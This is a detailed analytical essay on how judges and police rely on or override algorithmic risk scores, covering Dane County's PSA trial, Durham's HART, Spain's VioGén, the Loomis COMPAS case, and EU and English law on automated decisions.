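Random assignment makes it possible to tell whether the scores reduced mistakes, even though nobody sees what people with cash bail would have done on a signature bond. Suppose there are 1,000 defendants in each group. Without the scores, the judge gives 700 of them signature bonds, and 500 of those stay out of trouble. With the scores, the judge gives 750 signature bonds, and 535 stay out of trouble. Call the number who would behave well on a signature bond G. Because chance decided who went into which group, G should be about the same in both. The number of people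 who needlessly got cash bail is then:

without scores: G − 500

with scores: G − 535

The scores spared 35 people from needless cash bail, whatever the value of G, but led to 15 more failures, as misconduct among people released on signature bonds rose from 200 to 215. Neither figure requires guessing how anyone would have behaved, but whether the trade is good depends on how bad each kind of mistake is.

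Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges in the actual trial who saw the PSA followed its recommendation 70 percent of the time, but that neither kind of mistake became significantly more or less common. This was true for men and women, and across racial groups.

Like any agreement rate, the 70 percent doesn't show how much the judges relied on the tool. The right baseline is the agreement rate in the odd-numbered cases, where the judge never saw the recommendation. The trial could provide that rate because clerks calculated recommendations for those cases too.

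It is also important not to read too much into the lack of a significant difference. The trial included 1,891 cases, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi put the main outcomes at close to 30 percent. If the two groups were about equal, the standard error of a simple difference between them would be:

√(0.3 × 0.7 × (1/945 + 1/945)) ≈ 0.021

The observed difference would have to be more than about 4 percentage points to be statistically significant, and the true difference would have to be about 6 points for the trial to have a good chance of detecting it. The trial would almost certainly have detected a 15-point change like the one in Kentucky, but it could easily have missed a 5-point change.

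Poor recommendations may be another reason for the result. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that Ben-Michael and colleagues found the PSA's recommendations would have produced more mistakes than the judges made alone, mostly by imposing cash bail on people who didn't need it. If so, judges were often right to override them. This is nearly the opposite of what Angelova and colleagues found, but the two studies involved different tools, judges and methods, and overrides need not be equally good everywhere.

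*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Dane County data to examine how judges' reactions to an experiment could affect its result. The researchers divided the cases with scores among simulated judges, replaced some of the real decisions with the tool's recommendation, and measured how much the estimated effect changed. The simulations don't show how any real judge would react, but they are a good reason not to assume that the same tool would have the same effect on a different group of judges.

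The trial's main comparison, between signature bonds and cash bail, also leaves out some possible effects. Judges in Dane County can order monitoring, drug tests or no contact with a victim. If a high score led a judge to add electronic monitoring to a signature bond, the defendant's life would change considerably, but the case would still count as a signature bond.

### How modest the effects are

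Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude in their 2026 review that judges often override risk tools and that the tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. The evidence for frequent overrides is strong. In addition to the studies above, *Judging Risk*, an article by Brandon Garrett and John Monahan, cites a federal judge's finding that judges in Harris County, Texas, departed from the release recommendations of the county's pretrial services department as much as 66 percent of the time.

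"At most modest" fairly describes the results from Dane County and the effects on incarceration in Virginia and Kentucky. It fits Kentucky's bail decisions less well, because the reform there raised release without money bail by about half for most defendants. The review cites neither Albright's study nor Stevenson's article on Kentucky, and its authors acknowledge that it is not systematic.

The review also understates some of the evidence it cites. It describes a 2019 meta-analysis of 22 studies by Viljoen and colleagues as finding small reductions in incarceration, with an odds ratio of 0.63. If a court incarcerated 40 percent of people, that ratio would lower the rate to about 30 percent, which isn't a small change for a jail. A better reason to discount the result is that more than half the studies had a serious risk of bias.

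Dyevre and Shahvaroughi say that the evidence doesn't suggest over-reliance, and that the tool's declining influence in Virginia should calm fears of automation bias. The decline is evidence against the idea that judges grow more dependent on a tool as they get used to it. But frequent overrides don't show that judges check the recommendations they follow. A judge could reject 30 percent of recommendations because she disliked them and accept the other 70 percent without opening the file. The guideline errors that Bushway and colleagues studied show that some judges have followed mistaken advice.

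Averages can also hide large differences between judges. The American Constitution Society brief reports that judges in Kentucky and Virginia varied greatly in how closely they followed the tools. If one judge follows nearly every recommendation and another follows almost none, the court's average describes neither of them, and a defendant's outcome depends heavily on which judge hears the case.

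Where judges largely follow the prosecutor's bail request, a score that changes the request could also change the outcome, even if the judge never reads the score. Older research suggests that some judges decide this way. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 1975 study by Ebbesen and Konecni in which judges said they weighed many factors when setting bail but seemed to rely almost entirely on what the prosecutor asked for. Mandeep Dhami (2003) found that a similarly simple rule could account for bail decisions in two British courts.

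## Police and prison records of how often officers depart from a score

Court files rarely show what a judge would have decided without a score. Durham Constabulary, in north-east England, collected nearly equivalent evidence about its custody officers. In autumn 2016 the force asked them to write down their own forecast for each suspect without seeing the one made by its machine-learning tool, the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART).

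### What Durham's officers and HART predicted

HART puts each suspect in one of three bands, based on a forecast of offending over the next two years. High risk means a serious offence, such as robbery, wounding or a sexual offence. Moderate risk means a less serious offence, and low risk means no offence. The tool consists of 509 decision trees. Each tree votes for a band, and the band with the most votes becomes the forecast.

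Urwin (2016), in *Algorithmic forecasting of offender dangerousness for police custody officers*, compared officers' forecasts with those of HART in 888 cases. The officers had answered on screen whether police in the area would arrest the suspect again within two years and whether any of the new offences would be serious. The two forecasts fell in the same band in 56.19 percent of cases. The evaluation was not independent, since Urwin worked for the force and her thesis supervisor, Geoffrey Barnes of Cambridge University, had built HART with it. She nevertheless reports many findings that are unfavourable to the tool.

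Her percentages convert into these numbers of cases:

| HART's forecast | Officer: high | Officer: moderate | Officer: low | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 14 | 102 | 18 | 134 |
| Moderate | 31 | 354 | 118 | 503 |
| Low | 12 | 108 | 131 | 251 |
| Total | 57 | 564 | 267 | 888 |

An agreement rate of 56 percent is lower than it sounds, because both officers and HART chose "moderate" more than half the time. If each had used the three bands as often as they actually did, but with no connection between their choices, they would still have agreed in about 45 percent of cases:

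(0.151 × 0.064) + (0.566 × 0.635) + (0.283 × 0.301) ≈ 0.45

Officers' ratings differed most from HART's on who was high risk. HART rated 134 people high risk and officers rated 57, but only 14 people were on both lists. Officers rated 102 of HART's 134 moderate. HART's forecast would have kept those 102 people out of the force's rehabilitation programme, which was for suspects HART rated moderate.

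Urwin suspects that officers who were unsure chose the middle band because a wrong "low" could harm future victims and a wrong "high" could harm the suspect. Oswald, Grace and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models*, report a similar agreement rate, 55.5 percent, and say that officers avoided both high and low forecasts. In Urwin's sample, officers clearly avoided "high" but used "low" slightly more often than HART did.

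These results don't give an override rate, because the officers had not seen a forecast. Measuring their reliance on HART would require comparing these unaided judgements with what the same officers predicted or decided once they could see its forecast. Urwin left that comparison to later research. She thought officers might use the forecast when it confirmed what they already believed and disregard it when it didn't.

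### How far HART's accuracy fell

HART's developers built it from about 104,000 custody events between 2008 and 2012. They tested each of its decision trees on cases left out when building that tree, and estimated that HART would be right 68.5 percent of the time. Urwin then ran it on all 14,882 custody events from 2013, checked what happened over the following two years, and found that it was right 62.8 percent of the time. Labelling everyone moderate risk would have been right about 48 percent of the time.

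Accuracy fell much more for people who went on to commit a serious offence. In the developers' estimate, HART rated 72.6 percent of them high risk, but in the 2013 data it did so for only 52.75 percent. About a third of its high-risk forecasts were correct, though only 12 percent of the people it rated high risk committed no new offence at all.

Durham police most wanted to avoid rating someone low risk who then did serious harm, so the developers designed HART to overestimate risk. Of the people it rated low in 2013, 2.4 percent went on to commit a serious offence, compared with 12 percent of all suspects. Urwin concludes that the force could be 98 percent sure of avoiding such a mistaken low rating if officers followed the forecasts.

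The 98 percent figure is too reassuring because it counts the 108 people HART rated low who went on to commit a serious offence, but leaves out another 726 who did so after a moderate rating. Nearly one in ten people rated moderate went on to commit a serious offence, not far below the rate for suspects in general. A custody officer who took "moderate" to mean "not dangerous" would be mistaken, and the 98 percent figure would not show the error.

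### Whether an officer should have deferred

Barnes later compared HART's forecasts with officers' forecasts for people brought into custody between September 2016 and October 2017. *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending* (Thompson, 2022) reports that, in his preliminary results, HART was right 53.8 percent of the time and the officers 52.2 percent. HART's low-risk forecasts were right 78.8 percent of the time, compared with 66.5 percent for the officers' low-risk forecasts.

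In 1,000 cases, HART would be right in 538 and an officer in 522. If they agreed in about 560 of those cases, the same rate as in Urwin's sample, HART's 16 extra correct forecasts would all come from the other 440 or so, because forecasts that agree are either both right or both wrong. An officer who always adopted HART's forecast would therefore change about 440 forecasts and get 16 more right overall.

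Officers would therefore have gained very little accuracy by always deferring and lost very little by never deferring. That doesn't make the two equally safe, because a needlessly cautious forecast and a missed danger lower overall accuracy by the same amount. HART's developers, by contrast, deliberately accepted more needlessly cautious forecasts to avoid missing dangers.

The results for low-risk forecasts are more useful. About a third of the officers' low forecasts were wrong, compared with about a fifth of HART's. So an officer who was about to rate someone low and saw that HART disagreed had a good reason to reread the file, but not necessarily to adopt HART's forecast, because these rates cover all low forecasts, including those on which officer and tool agreed. Barnes would need to publish separate results for the disagreements to show whether officers or HART were right more often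 in those cases.

Thompson writes that, of the people who came back into custody for a serious offence, HART had rated 89.8 percent high risk and officers 81.2 percent. The officers' figure is hard to believe, because officers in Urwin's sample rated only 6 percent of suspects high risk, about half the share who went on to a serious offence in 2013. To reach 81.2 percent, officers would have had to start rating far more suspects high risk. The figures may count people rated either high or moderate.

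An officer would also want to know how the trees had voted, because a rating of "low" does not show how close the vote was. Urwin examined nine cases from 2013. In one, HART would have rated the suspect low by 198 votes to 196 for moderate, with the other 115 votes for high. Police later arrested the suspect for arson and grievous bodily harm, though a court found the suspect not guilty. In another case, 454 of the 509 trees voted for low.

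But the landslide forecast was no safer to rely on. Police later arrested that suspect for rape, although they took no further action. HART used only Durham's own records, while national police databases held intelligence, more criminal history and warning markers about this person. Urwin couldn't tell whether the extra information would have changed the forecast, but an officer who had read it would have had better grounds than a hunch for overriding the forecast.

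Durham stopped using HART in September 2020, according to Thompson, because of the resources needed to keep refining it under proper ethical and legal oversight. Kent and colleagues give the same reason but date the end to 2021. HART did need refreshing, because recorded violence and sexual offences had risen since the years covered by the data the developers used to build it, and Urwin thought this had probably reduced its accuracy. The force did not say that the tool's narrow lead over its officers influenced the decision, but such a small lead can't have made the expense easier to justify.

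### How Spanish police fill in VioGén

Spain's interior ministry has run VioGén since 2007 to assess women who report violence by a current or former partner. Officers see the computed result, and the software prompts them to indicate whether they agree with it. By January 2025, police had used it for more than 7.1 million assessments of over 831,500 women. The latest rules, in Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025, de la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad* (2025), took effect on 30 June 2025 with a new version, VioGén-2.

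When a woman reports her husband for threatening her, the officer handling the complaint fills in the risk form. The rules forbid her to fill it in herself. The officer should check her account against other sources, such as witnesses, documents and the husband, and finish an assessment before she leaves the station. The software then rates the risk as low, medium, high or extreme.

The ministry's book on the earlier system, *La valoración policial del riesgo de violencia contra la mujer pareja*, lists 39 indicators on the form used at the time, including weapons, jealousy, earlier violence against other women, pregnancy, and whether the woman thinks the man could kill her. A woman at low risk got a 24-hour police number and occasional phone calls. At medium risk, officers also patrolled past her home and workplace from time to time, and at extreme risk they guarded her constantly.

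Officers later fill in a follow-up form, which includes signs that the danger is decreasing, such as the man keeping his distance or joining a treatment programme. The developers designed the initial form to miss as few future attacks as possible, even if that meant overestimating the risk to some women, and the follow-up form to correct those overestimates.

### An agreement rate from 2014

According to the ministry's book, officers accept the automatic result in about 95 percent of assessments. The book takes this figure from a 2014 study by Zurita. Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) and AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* rely on the same study. The official and independent sources therefore depend on a single measurement, which predates both the 39-indicator form and VioGén-2.

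The figure has also changed as it has been repeated. Eticas, a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms, writes at one point that 95 percent of *officers* chose not to alter the score. The book's figure is a share of assessments, and a few officers could have made most of the changes. In conclusions that the AI Incident Database reproduces, Eticas writes that officers raise the risk in only 5 percent of cases. The book, however, gives a rate of agreement and doesn't say whether officers raised or lowered the score when they disagreed with it.

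Comparing this 95 percent with Durham's 56 percent can't establish that showing officers a score makes them follow it. The Spanish officer has just supplied the answers from which the software computes the level, so the two should agree more often than two separate forecasts would. Like any agreement rate, the 95 percent also includes every case in which the officer would have chosen the same level anyway.

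Eticas reads the figure as evidence that officers have handed the decision to the algorithm. It also says that nobody knows who is responsible for the result, a fair complaint about a system that determines how much protection a woman gets. But Eticas audited VioGén from outside, without access to the code or the data. It had been offering the ministry a free, confidential internal audit since 2018, and the ministry welcomed the idea but did not act on it.

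Eticas worked with the Ana Bella Foundation, a network of domestic violence survivors, and interviewed lawyers and women who had been through the system. In *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, 80 percent of the women interviewed reported problems and only 35 percent knew their risk score. Eticas admits that its sample was not representative. The findings are good reason to investigate how police handle the forms, but they don't show how often officers wrongly accepted a risk level.

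The ministry's own evidence is about prediction. Its book reports that the initial form still predicted further violence in a check on 7,147 new complaints from late 2016. The book concedes that any such test is hard to interpret, because police start protecting a woman as soon as the form shows a risk. If no attack follows, the level may have been too high or the protection may have worked. The same uncertainty makes it hard to tell whether an officer was right to raise a level.

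The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024) reports that by August 2024 Spain's government had still not released comprehensive data on how well VioGén worked and had refused to let outsiders audit the algorithm. The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reports that VioGén had more than 100,000 active cases in November 2024, about 85 percent of them rated at the lower levels of risk. Accepting too many of the system's results would be most dangerous for the women in these lower-rated cases, who get the least protection.

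The 2025 rules deal with some of the complaints. They abolish the lowest level, "risk not appreciated", and the ministry acknowledges that some women at that level later suffered attacks, which could be serious. Officers must now tell each woman her level and the main reasons for it when they agree a personal safety plan with her. The ministry also says that the system doesn't use machine learning and that its cut-offs don't change as it runs. In October 2025 it was still publishing statistics under the title *Sistema de seguimiento integral en los casos de Violencia de Género* (Ministerio del Interior, 2025). Outsiders would learn more about human oversight from an up-to-date count of how often officers change a level, and in which direction, than from further citations of the 2014 study.

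### Freer to raise than to lower

Under the 2025 rules, a Spanish officer may raise the risk level that VioGén-2 assigns but may not lower it, even though the officer formally makes the final decision and may disagree with the system. An officer who thinks the level is too high therefore has to wait for a later assessment. For medium risk and above, the first follow-up must normally take place within 15 days.

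The ban on lowering the risk level may be new. The ministry's earlier book says that an officer who disagreed could assign whatever level seemed most appropriate and give reasons, and it doesn't mention a ban. But AlgorithmWatch, also describing the older system, mentions only increases.

There is a good argument for allowing officers only to raise the level, because a woman may be killed if it is too low, whereas too high a level mostly wastes police time. But police time spent on one woman is not available for another. The initial form already errs towards caution, and allowing only upward corrections makes the result more cautious when it may be cautious enough.

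McLaughlin and Spiess's model predicts that officials who fear blame will depart from a low score more readily than from a high one. The rule also builds this pattern into the software by preventing officers from lowering a score, so the records can't show whether officers would have behaved this way by choice.

Durham's officers, by contrast, made their forecasts without seeing HART's, and rated the suspect lower than HART did in 238 cases and higher in 151. They had no reason to fear contradicting a warning they hadn't seen, and because HART deliberately overestimates risk, there was more scope for their ratings to be lower. Nobody knows whether they would have gone below a high forecast as often if they had seen it.

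Their forecasts also show how much a ban on lowering can change an agreement rate. Suppose Durham had adopted the Spanish rule, and officers had raised every forecast they thought too low. The 238 cases in which they thought the risk was lower would have gone into the records as agreement, because the officers would have had no way to register their view. Recorded agreement would have been 83 percent instead of 56, with no change in what anyone believed:

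(499 + 238) / 888 ≈ 0.83

### Forms, workload and reasons

Other features of the Spanish procedure probably also increase recorded agreement. Accepting the level takes one answer, while disagreeing, in the version that the ministry's book describes, meant choosing another level and explaining why. The 2025 rules allow officers to raise the level only because of signs that the form's indicators don't cover. An officer who knows that the husband has just found out where his wife is staying may have such a sign, but thinking that the software gives too little weight to jealousy doesn't count, because jealousy is already on the form.

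An officer can also change the level without overriding it. Police can redo the initial form as often as they need to until the case goes to court, for up to 72 hours, and only the last version enters the case file. This is sensible, because a witness may come forward on the second day and their account may change a "don't know" to a "yes". But an officer who dislikes the result could also reconsider a borderline answer and get a different level. The file would then show that the officer agreed with the computer, much as Colorado's court records showed agreement when pretrial officers corrected a defendant's answer about alcohol.

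Eticas, citing a 2020 work by Estévez Mendoza, writes that "some suggest" officers question the system less when their workload grows. This is plausible because writing reasons takes time and because each level brings compulsory protective measures. An officer who moves a woman from low to medium may be committing an already busy unit to patrols. A low override rate in such a unit could mean that officers trust the software, have no time to think about it, or can't supply the protection that a higher level requires.

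Durham officers completed their forecasts in about 80 percent of eligible cases. Urwin blames the gaps on problems with the computer screen and officers' reluctance to take on another task, and warns that some may have skipped suspects they found hard to judge. If officers had completed the missing forecasts, the agreement rate could have been anywhere from about 45 to 65 percent.

### RisCanvi in Catalan prisons

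Catalan prisons use RisCanvi, a protocol for assessing several kinds of risk. The ministry's book likens it to VioGén's follow-up form, which is used to monitor risk over time. *Three predictive policing approaches in Spain* (2025), a University of Valencia book, assesses both RisCanvi and VioGén from a human rights perspective.

Neither the Spanish police figure nor Durham's is a guide to how often prison staff change a RisCanvi result. A police officer may have met the couple an hour ago, whereas prison staff may have watched a prisoner for months and know much more that a form leaves out. Police and prison staff also face different consequences. If prison staff raise a prisoner's level and he loses his leave, the harm falls on him and nobody finds out whether he would have come back. A fair comparison with VioGén would need separate counts of raised and lowered results, and the rules on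 who has to approve a change.

### When the officer's judgement is the score

British police grade domestic abuse cases with the DASH questionnaire, which has no computed risk level for officers to depart from. Turner and others (2019), cited by Kent and colleagues, found that officers' predictions based on DASH were little better than chance.

That is a serious result, because who gets help depends on the grade. Police and other agencies hold a conference to plan the protection of high-risk victims. Victims graded standard or medium typically get little or no specialist follow-up. If the grades barely distinguish women who will be attacked again from those who won't, many women who need that help aren't getting it.

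The study doesn't show how officers would do with a good score and the freedom to override it, so it doesn't establish that they should simply follow a formula. In Durham, officers forecasting reoffending without any score came within two percentage points of the algorithm.

The poor result is also hard to attribute to either the officer or the form. Kent and colleagues describe the same problem with ARMS, the system that all 43 forces in England and Wales use for registered sex offenders. Officers consider six risk factors and five protective ones alongside a statistical score, then decide how high a priority the person should be. Two officers can follow the instructions and rate the same man differently without either of them overriding anything.

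## Legal rules on departing from a score and on challenging it

Under Spain's 2025 rules, an officer may raise a VioGén-2 risk level but not lower it. Few other officials have such a definite rule, and when they discuss whether a score binds them, they tend to treat three legal questions as one: whether they may depart from the score, whether they must justify doing so, and whether the person scored can contest the score.

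Whether an official may depart from a score, whether they must give a reason, and whether a defendant can challenge the score are separate legal questions. Kentucky's judges could reject the state's bail recommendation but had to give a reason, which could be as brief as "flight risk". A defendant may have no way to contest a score, even if the judge was free to ignore it. The group discussions with police barely covered whether officers know what the law allows, and in several countries even a lawyer would find this hard to determine.

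### What Eric Loomis could not see

The best-known American ruling arose from the sentencing of Eric Loomis in La Crosse, Wisconsin. Prosecutors accused him of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge received a background report with a COMPAS assessment attached, on which Loomis scored high for risk of pretrial, general and violent reoffending. The report also contained a warning that the scores were not intended to determine whether an offender went to prison or how severe the sentence was.

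When ruling out probation, the judge mentioned the score anyway, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history on supervision. Loomis got six years in prison and five years of supervision. He appealed, arguing that using COMPAS violated due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure.

Loomis could see his scores and a list of 21 questions and answers about his record, such as how many times police had arrested him (12). Neither he nor the judge could see how COMPAS weighed the answers, because its developer, Northpointe, treated that as a trade secret. An expert witness for Loomis testified that the court did not know whether the software had compared him with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. The two sides disagreed about how COMPAS took gender into account.

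In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence without a dissent. It reasoned that he had the same copy of the assessment as the judge, so he could correct wrong answers and argue that other facts made the scores misleading. This lets a defendant show that he has 2 arrests rather than 12, but he can't show that the tool gives arrests too much weight if nobody will tell him what that weight is.

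The justices also barred judges from using a score to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. Judges may not treat it as the deciding factor in whether the person can live safely under supervision in the community, and they must explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

A Wisconsin judge who uses a score must justify the sentence on other grounds, but needs no special justification to depart from the score. The justices expected judges to disagree with some scores. They cited the state corrections department's prediction that its own staff would disagree with the computed risk in about 10 percent of cases, but nobody had counted how often judges did.

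Chief Justice Roggensack added that judges may "consider" a score but not "rely" on it. The two are hard to tell apart in practice. The sentencing judge said afterwards that the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without COMPAS, and the supreme court accepted that the score had carried little or no weight. The judge may have been right, but people are bad at knowing what they would have thought if they had never seen a number. A defendant has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that the judge relied on an improper factor, and the main evidence will usually be the judge's own explanation.

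Justice Abrahamson would have gone further and required judges to assess the strengths and weaknesses of COMPAS on the record in each case. She also admitted that the court had not understood the tool well. At the hearing the justices repeatedly asked both lawyers how it worked and got few answers, yet they had refused Northpointe's request to file a brief.

### Warnings that may not change anything

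The court required every background report with a COMPAS score to include written warnings, covering five points:

- the developer keeps its method secret;
- the scores can identify high-risk groups but not a particular high-risk individual;
- some studies have questioned whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk;
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin;
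- its developer designed it for corrections decisions and not for sentencing.

*State v. Loomis* (2017), a comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, predicts that these warnings will not make judges suitably sceptical, partly because they leave out how strong the criticisms are. ProPublica had reported that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants as future criminals at nearly twice the rate for white defendants, a finding that Northpointe disputed. A judge who reads only that studies "have raised questions" can't tell whether to discount a score slightly or disregard it.

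The comment also argues that most judges lack the knowledge to adjust for a tool's faults even if they want to. Abrahamson's admission supports this, as does the later case of the judge who mistook a forecast of new criminal activity for a count of current charges.

The comment also argues that judges are under pressure to use these tools, because professional bodies and state legislatures endorse them and because judges may anchor on the score. It cites research suggesting that people seldom defy an algorithm, but court records from Kentucky and Virginia have since weakened this argument by showing that judges often override recommendations. A judge could still anchor on a score when she doesn't override it, and the comment doesn't test whether the warnings reduce anchoring. The comment favors having courts exclude tools with secret methods, or restrict them until more studies exist.

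*Loomis* binds only Wisconsin's courts. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, according to Wikipedia's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*. *Judging Risk* criticizes American criminal justice for lacking the detailed regulations found in other areas of law on what a risk assessment should contain, how experts should review it and what standard courts should use to review its use. A police officer in another state will therefore learn little from *Loomis* about what he may do with a score.

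### Decisions that EU law does not leave to a computer

In the EU, police and prosecutors handle personal data under the Law Enforcement Directive, which each member state must write into its own law. Article 11, in *CHAPTER II Principles* (2020), requires states to prohibit decisions "based solely on automated processing" if they have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them. A state may authorise such decisions by law if it provides safeguards, including at least the right to have a person at the authority intervene. Stricter conditions apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as race or health.

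Article 11 protects the person scored. It gives officers no right to depart from a score and does not specify when they must explain themselves. It covers only decisions made *solely* by automated means, so a force can avoid it by having an officer decide. It is hard to determine how much that officer must do, but one who clicks "accept" on every case without opening the file has only formally taken part in the decision.

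The best guide is a case about a loan, decided under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers most data use outside law enforcement and has a similar rule on automated decisions. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved, a bank refused a loan after SCHUFA had calculated how likely the applicant was to repay. The CJEU, the EU's highest court, had to decide whether the agency had itself made a decision or had only given the bank a number.

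As Verfassungsblog (2023) explains, nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically or that the rule covered refusals of credit. The disputed question was whether a score could itself be the decision, and the judges ruled that it could if the organisation receiving it "draws strongly" on it. They relied on the German court's finding that a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases. According to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, they feared a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted, because agencies could then avoid the rule by leaving the last step to somebody else.

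The reasoning could easily apply to a risk score. Suppose a national ministry computes a score and local officers detain almost everyone it rates high. If the score counts as the decision, an officer's signature does not take it outside the rule. Article 11 is worded closely enough to the GDPR that a court could read the two alike, but SCHUFA did not decide that. The body that scores and the body that decides are also less separate when a police force runs its own tool.

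Proof is also a problem, because a high agreement rate doesn't establish that officers draw strongly on a score. In SCHUFA the German court had already found that low scores *led to* refusals. A suspect would probably have to show that a score led to the police decision in the same way, and police files rarely contain the evidence for that.

### How much of an explanation?

The same court decided *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025. A phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check, and she wanted to know why. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach her result. A complicated formula would not be enough, but it might be enough to tell her how the result would have changed if her data had been different.

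If the company claimed that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which would weigh the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation. Northpointe never had to make such a disclosure in Wisconsin.

Eight American judges misread and then ignored explanations of what would have changed the result. This kind of explanation is more useful to a person contesting a score than to an official deciding a case. If she learns that one unpaid bill made the difference, she knows to check that entry.

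*Dun & Bradstreet* is harder to apply to policing than *SCHUFA*. It interprets a GDPR right to information about "the logic involved" in automated decisions. The Law Enforcement Directive gives people a right of access to their data, but does not list this information as part of that right, and states may restrict access to protect an investigation. The directive's preamble does mention an explanation of the decision as a safeguard. A suspect could rely on that, but the argument would be weaker than the phone customer's.

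### The AI Act's ban on predicting crime from profiling

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act of 2024 has also banned the use of AI systems to predict, based solely on profiling or personality traits, whether a person will commit a crime. Profiling means using automated processing of personal data to evaluate somebody, for example to forecast their behaviour. The ban would clearly cover a system that identified a man as a likely burglar because of his debts and address.

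The ban does not apply to systems that support a human assessment of whether a person was involved in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. So police who have fingerprints from a burglary may use software to help assess a suspect's part in it.

That exception fits an investigation better than a forecast. A custody tool like HART forecasts future offending and doesn't help establish whether the man committed the burglary. Whether the ban covers such a tool depends on the word "solely", since a score calculated from a criminal record is itself profiling. A force could argue that the officer's own assessment, and the evidence behind the arrest, take the decision outside the ban. The argument is fairly good, because the Act separately lists as high-risk those tools that assess the risk of reoffending "not solely" from profiling.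 Its drafters evidently expected police to keep using some of them.

Some risk tools may not count as AI under the Act. The Act defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer outputs from its inputs, and its preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. A points checklist could be classified either way, particularly if its designers took the points from a statistical model. Article 11 of the directive does not depend on whether a tool is AI, since adding up points automatically is still automated processing.

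### Oversight duties that police do not yet have

Article 14 of the AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The article is unusual in naming automation bias. Overseers must be able to stay aware that they may be prone to it, and to disregard, override or reverse the system's output. The Act will also require the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

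This is the closest EU law comes to explicitly allowing officials to depart from a score. It does not require them to give a reason, and knowing about automation bias may not reduce it. The duty falls on developers and police forces. A sergeant whose chief penalises every override would have good grounds to complain about the chief, but the Act would not guarantee that the complaint succeeded.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a decision that uses a high-risk system's output adversely affects them. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) points out that the organisation using the system must give the explanation, and that the right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. A police force would have to explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right would be valuable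 to a suspect because, unlike Article 11 of the directive, it can apply when an officer played a real part in the decision.

But the high-risk duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from the original date of 2 August 2026. According to its preamble, technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late, which made compliance harder than expected. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in listed fields and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* includes law enforcement among the fields with the 2027 date, so the 2027 date is the relevant one for risk scores.

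| EU rule | Will it apply in December 2026? |
|---|---|
| Limits on solely automated police decisions (Article 11 of the directive) | Yes, through national law |
| Ban on predicting crime from profiling alone | Yes |
| Duty to support staff's understanding of AI | Yes, in a weaker form since July 2026 |
| Human oversight, including automation bias | No, from 2 December 2027 |
| Right to an explanation of a decision using a high-risk system | Not in practice until 2 December 2027 |

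The table lists the right to an explanation as "not in practice" because the right depends on which systems count as high-risk. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that how far the right applies in practice depends on when the high-risk rules take effect. Existing tools may have even longer to comply, because the Act has a grace period for systems already on the market. Its 2024 text gave those intended for public authorities until August 2030.

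The amendments, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), left the ban on crime prediction unchanged. Two new bans, which concern intimate images made without consent and child sexual abuse material, start on 2 December 2026, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. A police force must take measures to support its staff's understanding, but the duty no longer requires any particular level of knowledge. A slideshow might therefore be enough, as might the training that officials in Colorado asked for.

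### England and Wales: keeping an open mind

In English law, an older rule, the rule against fettering discretion, applies to whether an official may depart from a score. A person given a discretion by Parliament must exercise it and may not bind himself in advance to a fixed rule.

In the leading case, *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1970), the government could give grants for equipment but had a policy of refusing them for items costing less than £25. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders at about £20 each. The House of Lords, then the highest court, allowed the policy as long as officials remained willing to listen to anyone with something new to say.

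A police force can therefore tell officers to take a high score seriously, or even to treat it as a reason for caution in most cases, but it should not tell them that a high score always decides the matter. Durham's rehabilitation programme, an alternative to prosecution, admitted only people whom HART rated as moderate risk. If officers could make no exceptions, someone rated high risk could reasonably have argued that the force had fettered its discretion. Durham might have replied that it was entitled to set admission criteria as long as it was willing to consider requests for exceptions.

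An official also may not hand a decision to someone else. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing* (1970), the housing minister had refused permission to dig gravel because his policy was to refuse whenever the agriculture minister objected. The court quashed the refusal because the agriculture minister had in effect made the decision. A custody sergeant who always adopts the computer's rating is in much the same position. But these cases concerned policies and advisers, and how the rules apply to police software is largely untested.

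A challenger also has to show that the official's mind was closed, and here too a high agreement rate would not be enough.

### What changed for British police in February 2026

The *Data Protection Act 2018* (2018) sets separate rules for automated decisions by police. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote these rules, with full effect from 5 February 2026. Before that, police could not make a significant decision solely by automated means unless the law required or authorised it. That restriction now covers only decisions that use sensitive data, such as race, health or biometric identification, and explicit consent is now another exception. Police may automate other significant decisions if they provide safeguards.

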